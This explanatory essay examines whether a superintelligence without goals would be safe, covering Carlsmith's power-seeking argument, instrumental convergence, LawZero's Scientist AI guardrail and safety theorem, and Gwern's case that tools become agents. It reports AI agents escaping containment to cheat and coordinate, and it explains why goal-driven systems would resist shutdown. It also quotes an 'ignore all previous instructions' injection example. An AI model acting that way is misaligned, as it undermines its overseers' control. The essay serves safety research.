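# Superintelligence without agency: what risk it would pose and what could be known about it

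## What a superintelligence without agency would be

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. The definition doesn't require such a system to have goals and act to achieve them, as a person or company does, but most writing about its dangers assumes that it would. If a system were far more capable than people but had no goals, what risk would it pose, and how could anyone know that it had no goals or what it would do?

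### Capability and agency

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in 2014, as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Carlsmith (2021) quotes it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, though his own argument for danger doesn't require a system that capable. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a higher bar. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do the work perhaps ten times faster. Genewein and colleagues judge today's models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for human-level general intelligence. They also allow that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances running in parallel rather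 than a single individual.

Neither definition mentions goals. But Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the Legg-Hutter score as a guide, though not literally, and that score presupposes an agent. It is the agent's average performance over all computable tasks, each with its own reward, with simpler tasks counting for more. A system that only makes predictions has no score until someone adds a rule for turning its predictions into actions. The score therefore combines intelligence with agency, which anyone asking about goalless systems has to keep separate, but it does not prove that intelligence requires agency.

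Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, separate intelligence from agency by splitting agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to learn and reason. Affordances are the means of acting on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome in the environment over another, all else being equal. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three to be at risk of escaping human control, and that removing any one would eliminate most of that risk. A superintelligence without agency would have extreme intelligence and no goal-directedness, but its affordances could be narrow or wide. Neither intelligence nor agency in these senses requires consciousness, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024),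 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, note that the usual argument for such risk does not assume consciousness.

Goal-directedness is the component that causes trouble. Every trained system has a training objective, and it is tempting to say that every trained system therefore has a goal. Bengio and colleagues disagree, and their example is a classifier, a program that assigns probabilities to labels. Suppose that pictures of a certain kind show a cat with frequency *p*, that the classifier reports a probability *q* of a cat, and that training scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Its average score is then

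*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is highest at *q* = *p*. The best-scoring report is simply the true frequency, and a preference for or against cats could only lower the score. Now let the trainer count cats double. The first term becomes 2*p* log *q*, and the best report moves to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For pictures that show a cat half of the time, the classifier now reports two thirds.

Bengio and colleagues count this tilt as a preference, though a very weak one, since the classifier does nothing to bring more cats into the world. Arguments about danger depend on a stronger kind of preference, a tendency to bring about certain outcomes that persists when circumstances change. A chess program has this tendency within its game, because it steers towards a win whatever its opponent plays. A language model trained only to match the distribution of human text does not have this tendency,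 on Bengio and colleagues' account, although the later training that makes such models helpful typically adds goals. Even without that later training, a model can serve as part of an agent if someone writes a goal into its input and carries out its output. A non-agentic system may be highly capable, but it does not select its outputs for their effects on the world.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a familiar case. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that earlier methods fell far short of experimental accuracy at this task. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that, in a 2020 contest's blind tests on 96 targets, AlphaFold2 placed the atoms of the protein backbone with a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length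 of a bond between two carbon atoms. The task doesn't require preferences about proteins or about what chemists do with the predictions.

Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold from superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain. A general system would also have to predict people, who, unlike proteins, have goals and can read forecasts about themselves. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can in principle predict honestly what agents will do, including their lies and schemes, without choosing its predictions to influence anyone. AlphaFold shows that superhuman prediction without goals is possible in one domain, but it cannot settle whether they are right about predicting people.

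### The forms that people have proposed

Proposals for a general system without agency come in roughly four forms. The oldest is the oracle, a system that only answers questions. The term describes what the system outputs but leaves open how it produces its answers. Carlsmith counts a question-answering system as an agent if it plans its answers in pursuit of an objective. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues notes that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed. An oracle of that kind is an agent with very few ways to act.

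A tool AI computes options or plans and displays them, and people choose whether to carry them out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example was Google Maps. The program ranks routes far better than a driver could, but it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise, and the driver may ignore it. Carlsmith makes the same distinction. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a system a planner in his sense, because the system does not write the plan to promote an objective of its own. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) later uses the term more broadly, for a system that enhances human abilities under guaranteed control, and a system could fit that definition while pursuing goals.

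A predictor only assigns probabilities to statements. The most developed example is the Predictor at the centre of Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero. The remaining proposal, from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), replaces the single system with a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. Drexler criticises studies of superintelligence for usually treating AI as the mind of a rational agent, a model that theorists first developed for idealised human decision makers.

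These forms overlap. An oracle might be a predictor with an interface for asking questions, and a collection of services might include some agents. Karnofsky's tool and LawZero's Predictor are specified as having no goals, but whether a given system meets that specification depends on what its training produced.

### What goals do in the argument for danger

The standard argument for catastrophic risk runs roughly as follows.

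1. Developers build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. These systems pursue goals, and nothing about their intelligence guarantees that the goals suit people.
3. Very different goals call for the same means, among them resources and continued operation, so the systems seek those means whatever else they are after.
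4. People need the same resources and can switch the systems off. A sufficiently capable system therefore has a reason to disempower people, and the ability to do it.

Carlsmith describes most exactly the kind of system the argument is about. It must have *advanced capability*, which is the superhuman performance in the first step. It must engage in *agentic planning*, meaning it has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to achieve them, and carries out those plans. It must also have *strategic awareness*, meaning the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and their environment. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than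 10%. Both estimates are for systems that meet all three conditions, and he gives none for a superintelligence that does not plan.

The second step relies on the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt this, arguing that a system with truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise them towards ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

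The third step is the thesis of instrumental convergence, and the argument depends mostly on it. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent is still around to act. The agent therefore has a reason to stay in operation even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop anyone from altering its goals, since an agent with different goals would no longer work for the present ones. It has a similar reason to acquire resources. Bales and colleagues imagine a system whose only goal is to prove theorems, and which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

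Researchers disagree about how far the convergence extends. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis, supposing that an agent's desires are random. He finds that rational choice still favours options that leave less to chance and options that preserve the agent's desires. Bales and colleagues describe his overall verdict as mixed, since it supports the thesis for some of the supposed common means but not for others. They also report a simpler objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that the thesis should be judged against the goals future systems will actually have, which human intentions and training methods will constrain. If those goals are untypical, a thesis about most possible goals may be true but irrelevant to those systems.

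None of these critics has to suppose that the system lacks goals altogether. If it does lack them, the first step of the argument still holds, because the system is still capable, but the second step fails because it requires goals. The orthogonality thesis then has no goals to apply to, and neither does instrumental convergence, since a means is always a means to something. The fourth step also fails, because people may still want to switch the system off, but it has no reason to resist. Bales and colleagues note that both theses rely on the assumption that AI systems will have goals, and that this assumption may deserve more scrutiny than it has received.

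A pure predictor would not meet Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness, because he requires that a system *use* its understanding of power in making plans. But a superintelligent predictor would still have that understanding, even without goals of its own to use it for. It could answer questions about how to take control of a country, or what would happen if its operators tried to turn it off, as well as any strategist could.

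Carlsmith thinks harm from systems that do not seek power would be easier to contain. He compares it to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. The power such systems already have limits the damage they can do, and they will not fight to keep it when people intervene, so he finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential. This argument is reasonable for malfunctioning machinery but less reassuring for a superintelligence. People who came to rely on a superintelligence's answers might give it a great deal of influence without its seeking any, and noticing an error in those answers might take more intelligence than people have.

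Removing the goals also makes a superintelligence harder to predict. Bostrom lists three ways to predict a superintelligence even if people cannot follow its reasoning: from the goal its designers gave it, from motives it inherited from a human template, and from the means that would serve almost any goal. All three depend on the system having goals. Someone who cannot foresee a strong chess program's next move can still foresee that it will beat a beginner, because it plays to win. No such inference is possible for a system without a goal. The standard argument then no longer gives grounds for expecting danger, but an observer also lacks the usual grounds for expecting anything else in particular, including safety.

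There are roughly five views of superintelligence without agency. Some people think such a system can be safe because it never chooses outputs for their effects. Others think training, competition or its own users would soon give it goals. A third group thinks answers alone can do serious harm, even if the system is indifferent to the result. A fourth sees the danger in the people and institutions that would use the system and come to depend on it. The most sceptical view is that nobody can know anything concrete about a superintelligence without goals, including whether it is dangerous or safe.

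## The case that a superintelligence without goals can be safe

The core of the case for safety is that a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone. It will make mistakes, but they will not serve a purpose, and people can look for and correct them as they would with any other instrument. The hard part is building an extremely capable system that really lacks goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) thought that ordinary software already showed how to do this, while LawZero's researchers think it takes a different way of training.

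### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to make a future AI safe by giving it a "Friendly" utility function, a goal consistent with what people want. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if the institute believed it had succeeded and a hundred exceptionally able people had checked its formal argument. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, he argued, and this one would risk the world on an untested theory. He preferred a tool like Google Maps, which has no utility function.

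Karnofsky's tool differs from an agent in one instruction. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with its likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring options. Because the tool has no goal, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the display to be misleading. He noted that nearly all existing software could run this way, including IBM's Watson, which could list its candidate answers to a quiz question with their scores instead of speaking one.

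He answered the objections he usually heard. If people used a tool to improve its own code, they could stop after a set number of rounds and have a better tool. If the tool needed more data, it could display a proposal for collecting them. When people told him that developers racing for power would build agents anyway, he replied that developers in such a hurry would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either. That is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but it does not reduce the risk from such a race.

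The argument depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky found it intuitive that intelligence always involves separate steps of this kind, though he was not highly confident. When people write a program line by line, they can see both steps and delete one, but in a neural network, training produces the scoring step. Even without an "execute" instruction, a trained network might select what it displays based on how it will affect the reader. Making such a tool safe therefore requires some control over what training rewards.

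### Recording who said what

Bengio and colleagues try to provide that control in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace unintended goals to two stages in training current language models. Developers first train a model to imitate human text. People pursue goals and try to stay alive, so the model plausibly picks up similar drives. Developers then reward the answers that human raters prefer, which favours outputs for their effect on people. The result may be implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified and that may not show in the system's answers. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points to incidents that year in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified".

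LawZero's design, the Scientist AI, starts by rewriting the training text, a step that its researchers call contextualisation. The system records almost everything as a communication act, a statement that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. For example, it records that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, and it records a greeting as the fact that someone said "Hello!". Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have actually run, and proven results enter as plain facts. "Someone claimed X" and "X is true" therefore have different grammatical forms, and a user who wants to know about the world asks in the factual form.

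The system might learn a great deal about what people say and very little about what is true, because people have written down most of their knowledge as claims, few of which would qualify as plain facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require that, whenever the data contain a claim that X, the system consider the truth of X as a possible explanation of why someone made the claim. They expect the system to favor the factual explanations because one fact can explain thousands of claims by authors in different countries, along with the related measurements, while an explanation based on speakers' habits needs a separate account for each speaker. They call this an assumption that experiments should check, and it is easier to accept for chemistry than for subjects in which many people have copied the same mistake.

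The rewriting is also meant to prevent imitation. A language model trained on threats learns how threats continue, whereas the Scientist AI has to explain why somebody made them. An instruction hidden in a document, such as "ignore all previous instructions", is recorded as the fact that somebody wrote those words. But the paper lists what contextualisation must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. The safety argument also requires training on contextualised data alone, which rules out starting from an existing language model. A developer would have to convert an enormous body of text and then train from scratch.

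### The Predictor

The component that learns from these data is the Predictor, *Q*. It takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability. An example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability that results from starting with a broad prior *P*₀ over possible causal models of the world, which favours models with short descriptions, and updating it on the data *D*:

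*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

The prior and the data determine this number, although nobody could calculate it exactly. Training reduces a loss *J*(*Q*) that equals zero only if *Q* agrees with *P* on every question. The loss does not depend on whether the Predictor's answers please anyone, or on whether one event happens rather than another.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it reports its approximation of *P* without any strategy. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, since *P* will be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes statements that may bear on a question, such as a proof sketch when the question is whether a conjecture holds. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over them. This allows slower, more careful reasoning and leaves steps that people can inspect.

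Bengio and colleagues also rely on the posterior to argue that a system can predict schemers without scheming itself. The system can give weight to the hypothesis that a malicious agent explains the data without having any aims about its own outputs. If that hypothesis became dominant, people could find this out by querying the system, and the posterior would also assign a high probability to the harms such an agent would cause. The argument is convincing for the exact posterior but less so for *Q*, a neural network that only approximates it and might deviate from it in ways that matter.

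The design's most attractive feature is that more computing brings the Predictor closer to *P*, which has no goals, whereas an agent with a bad goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Assuming that *Q* converges to *P* on the questions people are likely to ask, Bengio and colleagues prove that unwarranted confidence becomes rare, such as an answer above 95% where the posterior is below 90%. The result concerns the share of likely questions, so unusual questions, probably including those about an unprecedented disaster, may still get overconfident answers.

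### The scaffold and the guardrail

The scaffold, ordinary program code around the Predictor, handles any searches, tools or plans a task needs, and people can read and audit this code. The scaffold also controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm *H* if the system gives the answer and if it gives no answer. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and compares them. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold α or more, the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead.

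In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7. This is a factor of about 42, or an increase of about 3.7 in natural log-odds, and any reasonable threshold would block the answer.

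The whole system therefore takes account of consequences, but through a rule that people wrote and can examine. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to call an untrusted agent and have the Predictor check the agent's proposals. The combined system would then be an agent, and the claim that it has no hidden goals would apply only to the Predictor. The guardrail also works only if someone defines *H*, which they call an important and very difficult question and do not try to settle. Withholding an answer must also be safe, which it may not be when a doctor is waiting for one in an emergency. They leave such cases to separate analysis.

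### Consequence-invariance

None of this would help if training rewarded the Predictor for its effects on the world. Suppose a developer saved several versions of the Predictor, deployed each of them, and kept the one whose forecasts proved most accurate. A version that happened to push people into predictable behaviour would have an advantage. Consequence-invariance rules this out by requiring that the loss, the updates and the choice among saved versions not depend on what a Predictor's deployed answers bring about. Training may still penalise the Predictor for misjudging the chance of a flood, though not for causing one, so it can learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

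Bengio and colleagues turn this into a definition by means of symmetry. Take all the possible histories of the world, and consider a shuffle σ that rearranges them without changing the past or any prior probability. Swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin is a simple case. The Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle and every question,

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*).

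Its answers must stay the same when equally likely futures trade places. The same idea applies to training. Write σ*Q* for the Predictor that answers each question as *Q* answers the shuffled one. The loss is invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*). The training process is invariant if a step from one Predictor to another is exactly as probable as the same step between their shuffled versions:

ν(σ*Q*ₜ | σ*Q*ₜ₋₁) = ν(*Q*ₜ | *Q*ₜ₋₁),

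where ν gives the probabilities of training steps.

The posterior *P* is invariant under a shuffle. A shuffle doesn't change the data, which lie in the past, and by definition it preserves the prior, so every ratio of prior probabilities that makes up *P* stays the same. A half-trained Predictor usually isn't invariant because its errors are asymmetric, so the design requires invariance only of the loss and the training process.

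Two Predictors can be equally accurate even if one makes heads more likely when people use it and the other makes tails more likely. The definition excludes a loss that favours the first because someone prefers heads. If heads and tails were swapped, that loss would have to favour the second, so it would give different scores to *Q* and σ*Q* and would not be invariant.

In a larger example from the paper, a counter starts at zero and moves one step to the right or left at each tick. The Predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and the forecast sets that chance, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast between those limits is therefore correct once issued, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. A hidden goal could influence the choice without making the forecasts less accurate. For example, a Predictor that forecast 3/4 whenever the counter was below ten and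 1/4 whenever it was above ten would drive the counter to ten and keep it nearby, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated throughout.

The shuffle that matters here is a mirror, which exchanges right and left. Bengio and colleagues assume a prior over forecasts that is even enough for the mirror to leave it unchanged. Invariance then requires, at every position *z*,

*Q*(right | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*).

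Let *b*(*z*) = *Q*(right | *z*) − 1/2 be the push that the forecast exerts. The rule becomes *b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*), so *b*(0) = 0 at the centre. No invariant Predictor can steer towards ten, because it would have to push right with strength 1/4 at both 5 and −5, and the rule requires opposite pushes at those two places.

But zero is its own mirror image, so a Predictor that pushes left whenever the counter is right of zero, and right whenever it is left, satisfies the rule exactly. At full strength, it would keep the counter within one step of zero seven ninths of the time in the long run. A Predictor that always forecast 1/2 would be just as well calibrated, but its counter would typically be about 100 steps from zero after 10,000 ticks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not rule out a target of this kind. It also does not rule out a pair of mirrored targets. A Predictor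 could push the counter outwards to ten or minus ten and hold it there, and if both places were harmful, the symmetry would not prevent the harm.

The protection is complete in a variant where the positions form a circle and a random offset sets the starting point. Every position can then trade places with every other, so an invariant Predictor cannot favour any of them. How much the definition rules out therefore depends on how many shuffles exchange a given outcome with alternatives that a question can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. The gap could be large for the outcomes people fear. A shuffle can exchange "people lose control of AI" with another future of equal prior probability, but the formula imposes no constraint if no question of reasonable length describes that future. The informal ban on rewarding consequences still applies in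 such cases, though its exact relation to the formula is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues also concede that outsiders would find it hard to test the formal property from the system's behaviour.

### The safety theorem

If training doesn't reward a Predictor for steering the world, it doesn't directly select for a dangerous one. It might still produce one by accident, such as a network in which a goal formed as a by-product of learning. Theorem 5.26 of the paper bounds the probability of this.

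The designers first choose a harmful event *H* and a threshold A_safe. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers anything. The theorem then sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that the members of a band disagree with the posterior to about the same degree overall. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, when Predictors are drawn at random in the way that training draws its starting point. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every step *t* of training,

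Pr(*Q*ₜ is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is that the dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band training could reach, so the weighted average over all bands is too. For example, if at most one in a million Predictors in any band were dangerous at the start, and training multiplied that share by at most 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

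The usefulness of the bound depends on the two quantities. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that C_bad is finite. Even a finite C_bad can be so large that the product exceeds one, in which case the bound rules nothing out. The case for safety therefore needs the product to be small.

The argument that R_shell is small comes from geometry. Serious harm, on this account, takes many errors that fit together, because the Predictor has to underestimate the danger again and again while remaining accurate enough elsewhere to stay in use. Think of a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Let there be *d* dimensions, of which *m* matter for the harm, and suppose that all directions are equally likely. On average the harmful dimensions then contain a share *m*/*d* of the total squared error. The probability that they contain a larger share *v* is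 at most

exp[−(*d*/2) · *D*(*v* ‖ *m*/*d*)], where *D*(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

If 10,000 of a million questions matter, the average share of errors that falls on them is 1%, and the probability that this share reaches even 2% is below about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. With this many questions, errors almost never concentrate by chance in a particular small subset.

A real network's errors are not spread evenly across all directions, as the paper's appendix notes. If the harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can vary greatly with little change in loss, the exponent can collapse. The definition of R_shell is also difficult to use in practice. Networks with random weights almost never forecast well, so random drawing would not find the networks that R_shell describes in the low-loss bands where training is supposed to end. Bengio and colleagues suggest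 that sampling methods from statistical physics might help to reach them.

Their argument about C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. To reliably find a rare dangerous Predictor, training would need some signal of how close it was, and here it has none. Training would concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something the training algorithm responds to, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss. They think such correlations would be modest, and they propose checking this by comparing Predictors with similar loss to see whether these features predict which ones behave dangerously in tests. If the correlation turned out to be strong, C_bad would be large.

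For readers who doubt this, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument that does not use C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and using it with safeguards is then as safe as using the posterior with the same safeguards. This argument covers only the end point of training. The theorem is needed because training might produce dangerous Predictors before that point, and because nobody has unlimited computing power.

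### The chatbot calculation

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were well at the start. Causing it would take a long series of replies to each user, every one of which makes the person a little more vulnerable, and the guardrail would have to pass them all. Take 100 such replies for each of 100 users, which makes 10,000 errors. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the Predictors in a loss band makes any given one of them. If the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

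(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They add that the 1 in 100 is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, however, depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that one Predictor in a million has a general tendency to underrate the harm of flattery, and that this single flaw produces all 10,000 errors. The dangerous share is then at least 10⁻⁶, which is 19,994 orders of magnitude larger, and the share making any given error can still be 1 in 100. Or suppose that the errors come in five independent kinds, and that a Predictor that makes one error of a kind makes all of them. The dangerous share is then 10⁻¹⁰.

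We should expect a neural network's answers to share errors, because the same weights produce all of them. Networks are trained so that what they learn from some questions carries over to others, and their mistakes carry over in the same way.

The design has some defence against a shared bias. Questions about harm must make up a fixed minimum share of the training, so a broad bias on them would increase the loss. Bengio and colleagues also expect an error that serves a harmful plan to clash with the Predictor's other answers, since training penalises contradictions between a statement and its paraphrases or implications. This penalty works better against elaborate deception than against a blind spot, because a Predictor that underrated flattery everywhere would not have to contradict itself. The bias could also be hard to notice in the average loss. If 1% of training questions were about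 harm, and one in a thousand of those concerned flattery, it would affect only 1 training question in 100,000.

Dangerous Predictors may well be rare. But the calculation doesn't show how rare they are, so 10^−20,000 should not count as an estimate of the risk.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by what would happen. If the data contain no sign that some substance is poisonous, the posterior will not predict the poisoning, the guardrail will let the answer through, and the Predictor will count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is a separate question, which their theorems don't settle. This omission is serious for a superintelligence, because its most valuable answers would often concern things people have not yet observed.

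The broader safety argument also needs an assumption about how risks add up. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but many answers that are each acceptable may together be unacceptable. If each answer raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects added up, a thousand answers would multiply the odds by about 22,000, turning a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that the total risk stays within bounds if the guardrail follows the exact posterior. They say that whoever deploys such a system must check this assumption for the particular use, perhaps by setting a total risk budget for all the answers.

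They exclude several other dangers from the claim. The theorem does not cover harmful uses of an honest Predictor, or honest mistakes that follow no pattern and come from too little data or computing power. It does not show that an agent built on the Predictor would be safe, or that several Predictors would remain safe when they interact. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the data or the prior. They expect the design to resist hostile queries and planted text better than current models do, but don't claim to have shown this.

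The bound also can't be calculated for a real system, because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, neither C_bad nor R_shell is directly computable in practice. A stricter threshold A_safe doesn't necessarily make the system safer, since it counts more Predictors as dangerous and may therefore raise R_shell. Testers could search a loss band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that such Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search could have missed some.

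The paper supports the claim that moving the Predictor closer to the posterior both improves its forecasts and brings it closer to a target without goals. This is narrower than LawZero's statement, when it announced the paper, that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Each answer the guardrail withholds makes the system somewhat less useful, and nobody has yet verified that a Scientist AI could meet the engineering requirement of matching the predictive power of a language model trained with the same resources.

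### LawZero's progress by late 2026

The paper reports no experiments. At LawZero's launch in 2025, Bengio said he wanted to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He also said that a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A Scientist AI meant to control a superintelligence would therefore have to be superintelligent too.

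LawZero was still far from that in the summer of 2026. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), it had about 40 people, had not decided what its product would be, and was seeking federal money, partly for computing. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA, which it called essential to training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

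Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from 10 November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Later that month, LawZero's research page listed papers but no trained Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper interim experiment, which is to further train an existing language model on contextualised data with the new objective. This would break the rule against starting from a language model, so the safety argument would not apply to the resulting model, but researchers could see whether its answers became more accurate and less sycophantic.

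## The case that it would not stay without goals

LawZero's safety argument applies to a Predictor whose developers follow LawZero's rules on data and training. Many researchers doubt that a highly capable system would stay a pure predictor for long. Its owners might turn it into an agent because agents are more useful, training might give it goals by accident, or it might reproduce the goals of the people it learns to predict. Each could happen without the others, so each needs a separate answer.

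### People add agency because it pays

The economic argument starts with the time people take. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the steps left unchanged limit the gain from speeding up the others. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The person's share of the delay grows as the program improves. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which is human review. If the machine's nine hours shrink a hundredfold, the job takes about 65 minutes, and review accounts for 60 of them. A firm that drops the review finishes in under six minutes, about twelve times as fast as a competitor that keeps it.

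The reviewer may also stop helping. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a program's assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, made a related point in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. Karnofsky had expected software to keep making suggestions because most software already did. Yudkowsky answered that people notice the programs that need their approval and overlook the rest. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders within microseconds, all without human approval. He thought people were involved mainly where programs could not yet do the job alone.

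He also doubted that a planning tool would be simple inside. Karnofsky had pictured a program that scores every possible action and displays the best, but no program can check every action in a large problem. Even for Rubik's Cube, where anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of moves does, researchers took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20. A tool that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. It would also have to select an explanation of its plan, because nobody can read billions of rejected alternatives. If it chose the explanation for its effect on the user's beliefs, it would already be choosing outputs for their effect on a person.

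Gwern makes the more ambitious claim that agency improves intelligence itself, because a learner that picks its own data needs less of it. A learner might, for instance, have to find a hidden cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, where each example reveals whether one point lies above or below the cut-off. With random examples, it needs on the order of a thousand to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth, but if it chooses each point, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs about ten. In simple problems of this kind, the number of examples required for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

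Gwern finds similar choices throughout machine learning, including which parts of an input a network attends to, how long it computes, and which experiments it runs. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern also argues, in what the essay calls a trivial proof, that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can decline to act.

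The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, and it concerns performance, not safety. Most of the choices on Gwern's list also have nothing to do with goals in the outside world. A network can attend to one corner of a photograph without preferring one state of the world to another, and a rule that picks the most informative example is only meant to improve accuracy. AlphaGo is a harder case for defenders of tool AI, because it improved through rewards for winning.

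The economic argument has held up well as a forecast of what developers would build. The leading models now go through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and an algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Bengio describes three kinds, which reward models for solving problems with checkable answers, for completing tasks with software tools or other people, and for behaving in ways that raters approve of. Genewein and colleagues cite results from 2026 that include the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the autonomous discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. They add that any tasks still requiring people would become bottlenecks, which would raise the pressure to automate those too. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*,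 a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says developers build agents because they make business sense and users want them. Drexler had expected narrow tools to win in the market despite the advantages of agency, but the leading developers have so far bet on agents.

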